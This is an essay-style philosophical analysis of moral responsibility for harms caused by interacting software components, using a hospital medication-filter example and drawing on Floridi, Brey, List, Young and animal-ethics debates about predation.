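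### The allocation procedure

For that purpose, Floridi compares a group of agents to an artificial neural network, in which layers of simple units turn inputs into an output. The units stand for agents, and the output is the distributed moral action. The inputs stand for history, which includes past circumstances and choices already made. When an artificial network produces a wrong output, a training program works backwards from the error and adjusts the connections that led to it. Responsibility, he suggests, should travel backwards in the same way:

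1. Identify the distributed moral action.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat each agent in the network as equally and maximally responsible, unless it can rebut this.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat the process until the outcome is acceptable.

An agent can rebut the default assignment of responsibility by showing that it was not involved in the interactions that led to the outcome. A society makes the corrections through laws, codes of conduct and incentives.

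In the three-firm variant, the procedure begins when someone discovers the ten injuries. A's maker, B's maker, the integrator and the hospital each become responsible for all ten, rather than for a quarter of them. If A's maker then extends the 30-day period to 60 days, the injection is missing from the list for about one month in every three, down from two. If B's orders are spread evenly over the year, the number of injuries falls from ten to about five. Five injuries are still unacceptable, so in the second round the integrator connects B to the unfiltered record, which stops the injuries.

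The comparison with neural networks fails at the third step. Training adjusts each connection according to how much a small change to it would alter the error, rather than treating all connections equally. A method closer to training would put the most pressure on whoever could do the most to prevent the harm.

The equal default comes instead from strict liability, the liability without fault that the law sometimes imposes on keepers of animals and makers of defective products. Floridi treats strict liability as an inspiration, not a rule to copy, and he keeps responsibility with each agent individually rather than with the group as a whole.

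Floridi also borrows the concept of common knowledge from logic. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public announcement can produce it. If a regulator wrote privately to each of the four firms about the default rule, each would know the rule but might think the others had never heard of it. If the regulator told all four at one meeting, each would also know that the others knew. The integrator could then ask A's maker for a list of everything the filter hides and expect a helpful reply, because both would know that they would be held responsible for any injury. Floridi hopes that agents in this position will restrain themselves and each other, so that the harm never happens and no correction is needed.

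### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the procedure with two decisions of the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side if they don't endanger anyone, but not three. In a 1948 case where a third cyclist had joined two others, the court held all three entirely responsible, not just the third, because each could easily have put the situation right.

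The other case concerned the river Merwede, where the law allowed up to three boats to moor side by side outside the harbours. A fourth boat tied up alongside three others, and in 1931 the court decided that only the fourth was responsible. The other three would have found it much harder to correct the situation.

The court treated the two groups differently because it looked at how easily each participant could correct the problem. Causation doesn't explain the difference, since both offences required every participant; any two of the cyclists or any three of the boats would have been within the law. The court's approach fits poorly with Floridi's rebuttal rule, because the first three boats were certainly involved. He later suggests a more flexible version in which responsibility is proportional to an agent's ability to avoid the outcome. For example, one of those three boats might share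 the responsibility if it could easily have moved, and two cyclists might escape it if they were chained together and on their way to a locksmith when the third joined them.

In the three-firm variant, the integrator looks like the fourth boat. A and B were already on the market when the integrator combined them, and it can fix the problem by connecting B to another record. But A's maker might be able to fix it just as easily, by adding an exception for long-acting drugs. That makes A's maker like one of the cyclists, except that a cyclist can see a third rider arrive, whereas A's maker may not know that B exists. Ease of correction should therefore include how easily a maker can discover the problem. By that standard, A's maker has a good excuse until someone reports the first injury, and a much weaker one afterwards.

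In the run-time variant, a program brought A and B together, and nobody can hold a program responsible the way the court held the skipper of the fourth boat responsible. The court's reasoning would instead place responsibility on whoever can most easily change what the program selects, probably its developer.

Floridi's default can also assign responsibility where stricter definitions assign it to nobody. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) considers two factories that have each accumulated 20 kilograms of a pollutant. If responsibility requires the power to prevent the outcome whatever others do, nobody is responsible when one or both factories release their pollutant, because neither could have stopped the other. Under Floridi's procedure, both factories would be fully responsible if both released it. If only one did, the other could show that it was not involved.

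### Components that cannot learn

Although Floridi discusses mindless systems, his procedure assigns responsibility only to agents. He requires each node in the network to meet roughly the three conditions for agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, including the ability to learn by changing its own rules. Modules A and B follow fixed rules, so neither can be a node, even though both helped cause the injuries.

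These components cannot bear responsibility because they cannot learn, not because they lack minds. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's notice for a lecture by Floridi, describes his view that AI is a new kind of agency that acts effectively without understanding or intention. Even if he is right, assigning responsibility to a fixed filter would achieve nothing, because the purpose of assigning it is to make the node behave differently next time.

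In this scheme, each node is responsible for the whole harm, so excluding the modules leaves no share to reassign. The four firms would each be responsible for all ten injuries whether or not the two modules counted as nodes. If responsibility were instead divided equally among the six nodes, each would bear a sixth, and excluding the modules would leave a third of the responsibility unassigned.

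A module's exclusion affects what an investigator should do next. A node can in principle correct its own faulty rule, but if a fixed module's rule is at fault, someone else has to rewrite it or stop using the module. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* holds that designers are fully responsible for such programs, which supports looking past module A to its maker. However, the maker of a general-purpose filter could reply that it designed only the filter. The integrator designed the combination, which also consists of fixed rules.

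A version of A that adjusted its own 30-day rule might count as a node. This would not reduce anyone else's responsibility, so its maker could not use the module's ability to learn as an excuse. It may still be a mistake to call such a module an agent. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles satisfy the same three conditions without being agents. The module might likewise be only a part of something larger.

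A network made up entirely of fixed modules is a simpler case because it has no nodes. The procedure can't start until someone adds the people who built, connected or used the modules. Floridi therefore judges the results of interactions among non-agents but allocates responsibility only to agents. This makes his theory less radical than it first appears and raises the question of whether it adds anything to tracing what the developers did.

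Floridi's procedure adds little in the single-developer variant, where it leads to the same company as an investigation of the developer's acts. It also adds little if the integrator was careless. Investigators using it would start with four responsible firms, then ask how easily each could have discovered and corrected the problem. The answers will usually lead them to the integrator, which they would have reached more directly by investigating the developers' acts.

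The procedure does more when everyone was careful, because it requires each firm to help stop the injuries without waiting for someone to prove fault. Other theories support similar duties, including Kiener's account of answerability and Unruh's argument that people who innocently endanger others must try to protect them. But Kiener's condition may not apply to A's maker if the firm's obligations covered only what A does by itself, whereas Floridi's default needs no prior obligation. Floridi's default would include A's maker, which knows best what others cannot see in A, when the firms decide how to repair the system.

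### Unfairness, caution and causation

Floridi acknowledges that it seems unfair to hold careful people fully responsible for something they did not intend. He replies that the unfairness is sometimes real and simply tragic, drawing on Tony Honoré's idea of outcome responsibility, the idea that people can be responsible for the results of their actions even when those results are due to bad luck. In less tragic cases, he argues, common knowledge of the rule makes up for some of the unfairness. Dutch cyclists, for example, know in advance that all three will pay the fine.

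The reply works better for cyclists than for component makers. A's maker can learn from an announcement that it will be held responsible for harm from combinations, but not that anyone has combined A with B. The maker can then foresee harm only in the most general way, with no particular danger to guard against. The integrator has both specifications and can make much better use of the warning. Floridi also concedes that acting on such knowledge is riskier for some people than for others. A successful executive can refuse to go along with a bad decision, while a young employee who refuses may lose a job.

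How unfair the default is also depends on what "responsible" means. Floridi writes that an agent that causes a bad state is morally answerable for it, meaning open to blame or praise, but he also writes that the scheme's purpose is to prevent evil, not to blame or punish. If responsibility means blame, the default condemns careful firms for bad luck, and his appeal to tragedy does not justify that. If it means answerability without fault, they must explain what their products did and help repair the system, which burdens them but does not condemn them.

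Another objection is that the scheme is unrealistic. Floridi replies that people already use a cruder version when they blame presidents, generals and chief executives for mistakes those leaders knew nothing about. His procedure would spread this responsibility among everyone involved, and he expects some of them would then call for more caution.

Developers might become too cautious, because if any contribution makes a firm responsible for the whole harm, its safest course is to contribute nothing. In the earlier example, the prescribing system causes ten injuries a year but prevents 40 others. If A's maker withdrew its filter and the hospital had to shut the system down, there would be 30 more injuries each year. Floridi suggests incentives to take reasonable risks, such as insurance. Insurance can cover compensation, but a firm that mainly fears for its reputation may still withdraw. It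 would have less to fear if the default required only explanation and repair.

The burden of caution may also fall on the wrong people. A prudent cyclist might stop riding beside anyone, while a reckless one keeps joining pairs and relies on others to drop back. Floridi answers that reckless people remain individually responsible for their recklessness, that incentives can be adjusted, and that the other cyclists can complain to the one who cost them a fine. Complaining is harder in a software supply chain, where A's maker may not know who the integrator is.

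A more basic weakness is that the second step of the procedure requires identifying the network that caused the harm, but Floridi leaves the choice of a theory of causation to later work, noting only that his own approach is close to Hart and Honoré's. If every necessary condition of the harm counts as a cause, the network includes the nurse who gave the injection and the doctor who recorded the diagnosis. Neither can claim to have been uninvolved, so by default each is fully responsible for the patient's injury. Ease of correction would eventually release them, but it is odd to begin by holding a nurse responsible for the injury when the nurse gave the right injection on the right day.

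More detailed methods could avoid this. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg, 2019) combines formal models of cause and effect with probabilities that represent what an agent believes its actions will do. It also covers groups whose members could have prevented an outcome by coordinating. This approach could distinguish the nurse, who had no reason to expect harm, from an integrator that had reason to suspect it. Porter and colleagues also find that responsibility often extends across many people, but they suggest that a few key actors who had more control might be given more weight. On their account, people are morally accountable for a harm only if they fell short of a duty or standard, so the nurse would not be accountable.

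### Software suppliers and downstream users

Floridi treats everything that happened before the network begins as history, which enters the network only as inputs. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019), in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, point out that his procedure never passes responsibility back to these inputs. If the integrator bought A years after its release, A might count as one of them, and its maker would bear no responsibility. The paper therefore distinguishes two models. In the Fixed History model, existing software is an input, and its developers bear no responsibility for what others later do with it. In the Chained History model, the making of the software is its own network, connected to the later one, and responsibility can pass back from the later network to the earlier one.

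One of their examples is the interface through which Facebook gave other companies access to its users' data. The first network produced the interface, and the second, which included the firm Cambridge Analytica, used it to influence voters. Wolf and colleagues think the interface's developers and their managers are candidates for responsibility. But nobody thought of blaming whoever wrote the operating system the software ran on.

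They propose five features of software to help choose between the models. The table applies these features to module A.

| Feature | Favours Fixed History | Favours Chained History | Module A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the hardware | Close, like a device driver | Far away | Far away |
| Risk | Low, like a sorting program | High, like a program that learns after release | Predictable rule, but mistakes can injure patients |
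| Data | Not sensitive, like sums on a calculator | Sensitive | Medical records |
| Later users | Developer knows or controls them | Open to anyone | Any integrator that buys it |
| Purpose | General | Special | Special |

Most of the features favour the Chained History model, so A's maker is a candidate for responsibility. When the features conflict, Wolf and colleagues rely on judgement to weigh them. For example, a program that manages a computer's memory handles sensitive data, but they would normally treat it as fixed history because it sits close to the hardware and treats all data alike.

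The fourth feature is surprising, because control usually increases responsibility. The paper's example is a professor who writes a program to demonstrate a hacking attack. Restricting the program to a class of security professionals reduces the professor's responsibility for later uses, but carelessly posting it on an open website does not. The precaution seems to reduce responsibility, rather than the control that made it possible, because a professor who could have restricted the program but chose not to would have just as much control and a weaker excuse.

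The features also describe the supplier's product on its own, so they give the same result for Module A whether it supplies lists to B or prints wallet cards for patients. They can help to decide whether A's maker should have thought about later uses at all, but not whether it should have thought about B's use of the lists.

In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf apply the scheme to AI. They find that AI's risk, its data and the lack of control over its users favour the Chained History model, while its general purpose favours the other model. They also consider the philosopher Goetze's idea that developers can bear vicarious responsibility for what others do with their software, somewhat as parents feel ashamed of what their children do. Someone who wrote an open-source machine learning program might regret its use in a harmful product without being to blame. But Grodzinsky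 and colleagues insist that developers must first try to anticipate problems and reduce the risks, and that those who don't are more directly responsible.

*On Using a Model for Downstream Responsibility*, also by Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller, comes closest to the hospital case. It describes failures that arise from integrating updated software into a system when neither has a flaw. The three writers also consider adding a feature to their scheme for existing software that meets its specification, passes every test and still contributes to harm, but they decide against it because there are "perhaps very few" such situations. Nobody has measured how common these situations are in deployed systems, but Zhang and colleagues produced dozens of examples in simulated ones, and developers now combine far more ready-made parts than they did when the scheme first appeared.

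Wolf and colleagues recommend that developers keep a record of software provenance, showing who wrote each part of a system and when they revised it. With that record, an investigator could carry out the second step of Floridi's procedure in minutes and would know whom to call about the 30-day rule. Before release, the integrator would instead have needed a statement from A's maker of which drugs the filter hides and one from B's maker of which drugs the conflict check must receive.

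## Judging the arrangement instead of its parts

Neither of those two statements looks wrong when read alone. A filter may hide injections after 30 days, and a conflict check may need a list of every active drug. The problem lies in the connection between them. Brey argues that moral philosophers should study such connections directly, which he calls structural ethics. It examines networks of people, artefacts, animals, natural objects and organisations that together determine an outcome or someone's conduct. Brey wants it to stand alongside the ethics of individual people. He keeps the standard conception of a moral agent, so modules A and B are not agents on his view.

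### Moral factors

Brey's basic term, "moral factor", covers anything in a network that helps to determine a moral outcome or influences how someone behaves morally. A factor is positive if it helps to uphold a particular moral principle and negative if it works against that principle. It is intentional if somebody meant it to have that effect, and accidental otherwise. If the principle is that people ought to drive safely, a speed bump is a positive intentional factor, and a pothole that happens to slow the traffic is a positive accidental one. Spilled oil is a negative factor, intentional if someone spilled it on purpose and accidental if it leaked from a lorry.

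The classification of the hospital's modules depends on the principle and on the rest of the arrangement.

| Module | Moral principle | Rest of the arrangement | Kind of factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Doctors should have time for their patients | Any | Positive, intentional |
| A | No patient should receive conflicting drugs | Doctors check the full record and write the orders | None |
| A | No patient should receive conflicting drugs | B places the orders | Negative, accidental |
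| B | No patient should receive conflicting drugs | B reads the complete list | Positive, intentional |
| B | No patient should receive conflicting drugs | B reads A's shortened list | Negative, accidental |

If someone deliberately waits until day 31 to trigger the dangerous order, both modules become negative intentional factors, even though their code has not changed. Brey accepts this kind of dependence, since he denies that morality can reside in an artefact regardless of its surroundings. But he also thinks it is useful to study one artefact across many possible networks. An engineer could connect A to 50 programs that read medication lists and count how many of them then miss an active drug. The engineer would learn much more about A from that count than from any test of A alone.

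The distinction between intentional and accidental factors is a poor guide to blame, because it depends on what people intend and ignores what they know. An integrator that ignores a pharmacist's warning is to blame, but it doesn't intend to injure anyone, so the modules remain accidental factors. Being a moral factor doesn't make a person blameworthy either. The nurse who gives the injection is a moral factor but did nothing wrong. This gives Brey's vocabulary an advantage over Floridi's procedure, which holds everyone in the causal network fully responsible until they rebut that presumption.

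### Analysing, evaluating and prescribing

Structural ethics has three tasks: to analyse how an arrangement produces its moral results, to evaluate the arrangement, and to prescribe a better one. Brey illustrates evaluation and prescription with surveillance cameras in a public place. To evaluate how well such a system protects privacy, an investigator has to look at the cameras and software, the operators' behaviour, the rules they follow, and who can enter the monitoring room. The investigator can then recommend better software, more training for the operators, or a lock on the door.

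In the hospital, the analysis would trace how A's 30-day rule leads to B's order. An evaluation that calls the arrangement bad must also say which alternatives were available, because the hospital's system may be better than no system but worse than the same system with B connected to the full record. The prescription is then to connect B to the full record or to have a pharmacist check its orders.

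An investigator can carry out all three tasks before anyone is hurt, and without having to identify anyone who acted badly. This makes structural ethics especially useful in the run-time variant, where no person chose to combine A with B. The investigator can still judge the pair, the catalogue that contained both modules, and the software that selected them.

An agent-focused theorist might reply that a "bad arrangement" is just one that people have reason to change. That works once somebody knows about the conflict. But nobody knew on the day of release, when patients were already in danger, and it seems natural to say that something was already wrong with the system. Consequentialists can agree, so Brey's revision is modest. He judges arrangements as good or bad but holds that only people bear moral responsibility, which can include responsibility for an artefact that is a moral factor.

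### Artefacts as moral agents

Brey developed structural ethics as an alternative to the bolder proposal that artefacts are moral agents. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992) describes trying to drive without a seat belt. A light flashes and an alarm sounds until, after twenty seconds, he gives in and buckles it. He asks whether the morality is in him or in the car, and concludes that he, the car, its engineers and the police together make him moral. He calls a rule such as "if the car is moving, the driver wears a belt" a program of action. Engineers can assign parts of such a program to people or to things. For example, a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all slow down the same cars. Brey interprets Latour as holding that anything that carries a program enforcing a moral rule is a moral agent.

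Latour suggests finding out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without A, a clerk might cross old entries off the medication list every morning. If one was for an injection given every three months, the clerk might hesitate and ask a pharmacist. A's maker delegated crossing out entries to software, but not stopping to ask when unsure. The exercise helps designers notice work that people did without anyone writing it down.

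Verbeek (2016) uses Latour's idea of delegation to argue that engineers should not judge a technology only by its function, because even a technology that works as intended also shapes people's actions. One of Latour's examples is a hydraulic door closer that takes its energy from whoever pushes the door open. It closes the door gently and reliably, but Latour's grandmother and small nephews are not strong enough to get in without help.

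Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson reached a similar view through a different argument in a 2004 paper that Brey discusses. They hold that agency requires causal effects and intentionality, meaning directedness at something, but does not require a mind. A telephone is directed at human fingers and ears because its designers made it that way. A speed bump is an agent because it is directed at cars, whereas a pothole is not an agent because nobody designed it. The people who gave the speed bump this directedness, above all its designers, are responsible for what it does. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2009), a later chapter, Johnson and Powers compare computers to people whose job is to act on behalf of others.

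Johnson's solo paper *Computer systems* (2006) makes a more limited claim. Computers belong to the moral world, but they are not moral agents by themselves, because they cannot freely form an intention to act. She argues that moral evaluation should cover the designer, the artefact and the user. She imagines a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded.

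The landmine's designer meant it to explode under whoever stepped on it, but nobody directed either of the hospital's modules at a dangerous order. A is directed at old entries and B at conditions that need treatment, and the injuries come from how the two fit together. By Powers and Johnson's own test, each module resembles a speed bump, but their interaction resembles a pothole. Calling the modules agents therefore does not make their designers responsible for harm from their interaction.

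Another of Johnson's arguments is more helpful. She describes a program that learns better ways to break into computers as it spreads, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly what it does. She argues that their ignorance doesn't excuse them, because releasing something they may not fully understand is itself risky. The same argument applies to an integrator that releases combinations it has not examined, whether or not artefacts are agents.

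Brey objects that calling artefacts agents blurs the difference between actions and events. A speed bump slows cars down without intending to, so a full explanation would mention the designers and traffic controllers who intended cars to slow down and used the bump to achieve this. The difference affects how people can respond. They can ask a police officer for reasons, dispute them and perhaps change the officer's mind, but they can only rebuild or remove a speed bump.

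Latour would not accept Brey's starting point, because he denies that action and behaviour differ in a basic, natural way. But Brey's distinction doesn't depend on that, because he judges concepts by whether they bring out important things without hiding others. His distinction passes that test for tracing responsibility. An investigator can ask the integrator why it never compared the two specifications, and a good answer might excuse it, but there is no comparable question to ask module A. Brey's disagreement with Powers and Johnson matters less in practice, since they also assign responsibility to people.

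### When the whole might be an agent

Even if no module is an agent, the system they form might be one, just as a person has beliefs although no single brain cell does. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) argues that some organisations are agents over and above their members, and that some AI systems can be agents in the same sense. On his account, an agent must have three things: states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings to bring about what it wants, given how it represents things. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions.

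List's evidence that an organisation meets these conditions is that nobody can explain its behaviour well without attributing aims and beliefs to it. Economists explain firms this way, and political scientists explain states this way. The pedestrians in a street at a given moment are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent either, so villagers who build a well together may remain separate agents.

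Modules A and B together fail this test, because two short rules already predict every order. List suggests that systems with such limited capacities may be best seen as advanced tools.

The hospital as a whole is a much better candidate. It has aims, keeps records, and makes and revises plans, partly through the two modules. List adds that to be fit for blame, it must meet the usual conditions of control and knowledge, and be able to make and respond to judgements about right and wrong. An organisation can gain that last ability through an ethics committee or a compliance department, if these affect what it does.

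This can matter when knowledge is scattered. Suppose a pharmacist at the hospital knows which injections last three months, and a technician there knows that A hides entries after 30 days. Neither can see the danger alone, but the hospital had access to both facts and could have brought the two together. List cites the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. He would hold the company itself responsible. The same reasoning applies to the developer in the single-developer variant, if one team wrote A and another wrote B. It doesn't apply to the three firms as a group, because firms that merely buy from and sell to each other have no common aims or decisions.

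A team of AI programs is harder to classify. For example, several language models might share a memory and work together to arrange patients' discharge from hospital. If the pharmacy's database goes offline, they find the information elsewhere. If an engineer replaces one model, the rest carry on with the same task. A shared goal explains this flexibility better than a list of rules would, which is some evidence that the team is an agent. But if one program sets every goal and the others only carry out its instructions, that program is a better candidate for agency than the team, because it uses the others as tools.

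A team can also reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose three programs review a proposed order:

| | Patient needs the drug | No conflicting drug | Place the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Program 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the system takes a majority vote on each of the first two questions and places the order when both answers are yes, it places this one, although two of the three programs reject it. List cites mathematical results showing that the same problem arises in human groups. A group that keeps its judgements consistent cannot, in general, settle every question from its members' views on that question alone. He therefore thinks a group's attitudes can differ from its members' attitudes. The example falls short of agency, however, because the result comes from a simple vote-counting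 rule, which has no aims.

If a team of programs did qualify as an agent, its developers would not escape responsibility. List compares developers to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Unlike most parents, developers design the system for a purpose, and List holds that designers, owners and operators keep the responsibilities of their roles, including a duty to take care before release. The system's decision also would not necessarily break the causal chain in Hart and Honoré's sense, because a system that cannot detect the injection does not make an informed decision.

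The patients would be worst off if the system were an agent that could not make moral judgements. It would not deserve blame, just as the bear that steals food from campers does not, and its developers could cite its independence in their own defence. List therefore proposes that regulators let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or if legal representatives take full responsibility. He did not claim that any system existing when he wrote could give and respond to moral reasons. Language models now discuss such reasons fluently, but whether they make moral judgements of their own is part of the unresolved dispute about their agency. For now, it is safer to require legal representatives to take full responsibility.

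### Who has to change a bad arrangement

Judging the arrangement to be bad does not identify anyone who has to change it. In the three-firm variant, A's maker, the integrator and the hospital could each stop the injuries without the others' help, so each can agree that the system is bad and wait for another to fix it. Brey says that analyzing the network can help assign responsibility to the people in it, but he gives no rule for doing so.

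One answer is to look at people's roles. Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, argues that individuals are responsible for unjust structures through their social roles, such as employer, colleague or citizen. In the three-firm variant, the integrator's role is to make the parts work together, so it has the first responsibility for the repair. A role can also demand more than a contract does. For example, a teacher who notices that a pupil has stopped eating should do something, even if the job description doesn't require it. But in the run-time variant nobody has the role of integrator, and a firm that writes its own contracts may describe its role narrowly, as it does its software.

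Another answer is to look for whoever can redesign the arrangement. This works better in the run-time variant, since the developer of the selecting software can stop it from pairing A with B, and whoever runs the catalogue can remove one of them. But this power seems to create a responsibility to repair only when combined with some connection to the harm. The company that supplies the hospital's operating system could perhaps block module B, but it would be strange to say that it has a responsibility to do so.

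In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young tries to explain that connection. Her main example is clothing made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which divided the work among factories and people sewing at home. Factory owners say that competition prevents them from paying more, and shoppers never meet the workers. Young calls the result structural injustice, which exists when many people, acting within accepted rules, together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while others benefit.

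Young does not reject ordinary blame, which she calls the liability model. Managers who have workers beaten are guilty of crimes. But she adds a second model, on which everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even if nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular contribution. This responsibility differs from liability in five ways:

- Finding one party responsible does not release the others.
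- It questions normal practices and does not look only for departures from them.
- It is mainly concerned with changing the future.
- All the participants share it.
- They can fulfil it only by acting together.

Young's model fits the practices behind the hospital's ten injuries better than the injuries themselves, which investigators can trace to two rules and the integrator can stop without anyone's help. Suppose component makers normally publish only short specifications, integrators rely on the makers' own tests, and hospitals buy the cheapest system. Each firm behaves as its competitors do, and patients in many hospitals bear the risk. No single firm can change these practices. Applying the model here stretches Young's definition, since a risk of injury from software is not obviously domination or deprivation, but here too ordinary conduct leads to a harm that nobody chose.

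Young's model also gives victims some responsibility, because sweatshop workers have the strongest interest in reform and know the most about conditions in the factories. That reasoning applies to doctors and pharmacists, who work under the same practices and are often the first to notice when an order makes no sense. It doesn't apply to the hospital's patients, because they can't see the medication list or the modules.

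Young says that participants with more power to influence a process have more responsibility for changing it, but she leaves the full account of degrees for later work. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) argues that she also needs to clarify what counts as a connection, which is the same difficulty that arises with the operating-system supplier. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth argues that she neglects the role of emotions in moral life, and so leaves unexplained why anyone would act on this kind of responsibility. Young herself thinks that blame often makes people defensive and leads them to look for someone else to accuse, and that they cooperate more readily when nobody accuses them.

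Firms have another reason not to act, because an integrator that tests its combinations thoroughly has higher costs than one that doesn't. Young describes the same problem among clothing factories, where decent employers fear that less scrupulous ones will undercut them. The usual remedy there is a minimum standard that the state enforces on everyone. A testing requirement for all integrators would work the same way, because careful firms would no longer lose customers to competitors that skip the tests.

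## The same dispute about harm among animals

A testing requirement would oblige people to prevent harm that nobody intends. Philosophers who write about animals have argued for decades over how far such obligations extend. Like the bear that steals food from campers, a wolf that kills a sheep is an agent but not a moral agent. They disagree about whether it still wrongs the sheep and whether people have to step in. Their dispute is a useful test for theories of interaction harm because they have had to work out what follows from each answer. If a wolf can't wrong anyone, neither can a filter with a 30-day rule, since the filter isn't an agent at all.

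### Regan on wolves and sheep

In *The Case for Animal Rights*, first published in 1983, Regan (2004) argues that many animals remember, want things and care about what happens to them. To avoid disputes over borderline cases, he mostly confines his claims to mentally normal mammals at least a year old. He thinks they have the same inherent value as people and the same right to respectful treatment, so nobody may harm them merely because others would benefit.

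Critics replied that if a sheep has a right not to be killed, people must protect it from wolves as well as from butchers. People would then have to separate predators from prey wherever they could. Many philosophers find this absurd, and some take it as proof that animals have no rights.

Regan answers that justice requires people to assist the victims of injustice, and that only a moral agent can commit an injustice. The wolf harms the sheep without violating its rights, so justice doesn't require a rescue. Abbate (2016), in *How to Help when It Hurts*, describes a contrasting case, a lion called Sophia. A circus took her from the wild, declawed her and pulled out her canine teeth. People wronged Sophia, so they owe her food, shelter and medical care. On this theory, justice requires people to assist the hospital's ten patients if a developer was negligent, but not if everyone took reasonable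 care.

### The boulder and the bear

The philosopher Dale Jamieson tested Regan's answer with five cases. In each, a boulder rolls towards a man on a mountain, and only a shouted warning can save him. In the first three, a woman pushes the boulder on purpose, or dislodges it by stepping or sneezing. In the other two, a wolf or a landslide sets it moving. Regan's theory seems to require a warning when the woman pushes the boulder but not when the wolf or the landslide moves it, even though the man needs the warning just as much.

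In his 2004 preface, Regan replied that justice is not the only source of duties. As Ross (2020) explains the reply in *Five Misguided Attempts to Defend Speciesism*, people also have a duty of beneficence, to help others in need, which requires them to warn the man and to save a child from a wolf. On this account, the duty doesn't extend to the sheep, because wild animals are competent to run their own lives and people respect that competence by leaving them alone. Ross finds this unconvincing. In some species only a few of the young reach adulthood, so a species may survive well while most of its members do not. Healthy adult humans are also competent, but nobody would refuse to save one from a wolf out of respect for that competence.

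The appeal to beneficence also creates a new problem. Ross imagines that Tom, out walking with a rifle, sees a bear charging at a stranger called Peter. Regan accepts four claims that bear on what Tom may do:

1. Only moral agents can violate rights.
2. People may kill an attacking animal in self-defence.
3. Animals and humans have an equal right to respectful treatment.
4. Justice takes precedence over beneficence.

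The bear isn't a moral agent, so it doesn't violate Peter's rights. Shooting it would violate the bear's rights, and Tom's duty to help Peter can't outweigh them. Tom therefore must not shoot, and by the same reasoning Peter may not defend himself, which contradicts the second claim. Ebert and Machan (2012), in *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals*, likewise conclude that Regan's theory sometimes implies a duty not to help someone in danger, which Regan never intended.

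This problem doesn't arise when the threat is software. Module B has no right to go on placing orders, so a technician who switches it off to protect a patient doesn't wrong it. Milburn (2015) similarly argues in *Rabbits, stoats and the predator problem* that saving the man from Jamieson's boulder doesn't interfere with any being that has rights, whereas stopping a wolf might. Regan's theory, with beneficence added, can therefore require people to help the ten patients even if nobody wronged them. But it gives the integrator no more reason to help than it gives anyone else who could help as easily.

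### Rights violations without a moral agent

One way to let Tom shoot is to give up the claim that only moral agents can violate rights. Ebert and Machan examine a version of Regan's theory without this claim, which Judith Thomson's theory of rights also rejects. In her example, the wind blows a heavy man off a cliff, and he will crush you unless you move an awning. Moving it will send him to his death on the rocks. She thinks you may move it because he is about to violate your right not to be killed, even though he is completely innocent.

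Michael Otsuka objects that a helplessly falling man has no more power to violate rights than a falling stone does. Ross adds that Regan and Thomson both pair rights with duties. If Peter has a right against the bear, the bear has a duty to Peter, but it can't understand a duty or choose to fulfil it.

The revision also brings back the worry about policing nature. If the bear violates Peter's rights, then the wolf violates the sheep's, and predation becomes an injustice that people ought to regulate. Alasdair Cochrane tries to avoid this conclusion by arguing that prey have no right against animals that must kill to survive. Ross replies that the same argument would mean that Peter has no right against a hungry bear.

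Ebert and Machan find it less plausible to bring morality into the wild than to give up the rights that would require it. They suggest either rejecting animal rights altogether or adopting a roughly libertarian theory, under which justice doesn't require people to help others whose rights are under attack. Parents or a state could still have special duties to a particular child. Milburn objects that anyone who could easily save a child they didn't know from a lion would have to do so.

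The revision is even harder to apply to software. Thomson's falling man would kill you by himself, but neither A nor B injures anyone alone. The pair would therefore have to be the violator, but two fixed rules can't owe a patient anything, separately or together.

### Duties that start from the victim

A duty to help may not require a rights violation. McMahan argues in *The Moral Problem of Predation* that suffering is bad for whoever experiences it, so anyone who can prevent it has a reason to do so, whatever its cause. Other considerations can outweigh this reason, and McMahan thinks it is usually weaker than the reason not to cause suffering.

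Cowen (2003), in *Policing Nature*, observes that people would stop a deadly tornado if they could, although a tornado has no moral agency. In his view, agency matters when people decide whether to punish a killer, but it doesn't weaken the case for preventing the killing. The term "prevent-worthy", from an exchange between Benatar and Peter Alward, describes an act that others should stop even if nobody can blame whoever does it, and the dangerous drug order is a clear example.

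Cowen also considers the fights to the death between animals that the Romans staged. He grants that a fight may be worse because people arranged it, but only because one animal's slaughter of another is already bad. An interaction-focused theorist could say the same of A and B. The injuries are bad even in the run-time variant, where nobody chose the pair, and may be worse if an integrator chose it.

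The usual objection is again that people would have to police nature. Cowen and McMahan partly accept that consequence. Cowen recommends cheap measures, such as spending less on protecting endangered predators. McMahan concedes that getting rid of predators today would probably backfire, because their prey would multiply and then starve, but he expects ecologists to learn how to avoid this. Milburn argues that ignorance can't justify leaving nature alone in every case. He imagines an island of rabbits and stoats in a drought, where experts are almost certain that bringing water would do no harm. If people must bring it, he sees no reason in principle why they shouldn't eventually reorganise nature to end predation, and he thinks a theory of animal rights should avoid that conclusion.

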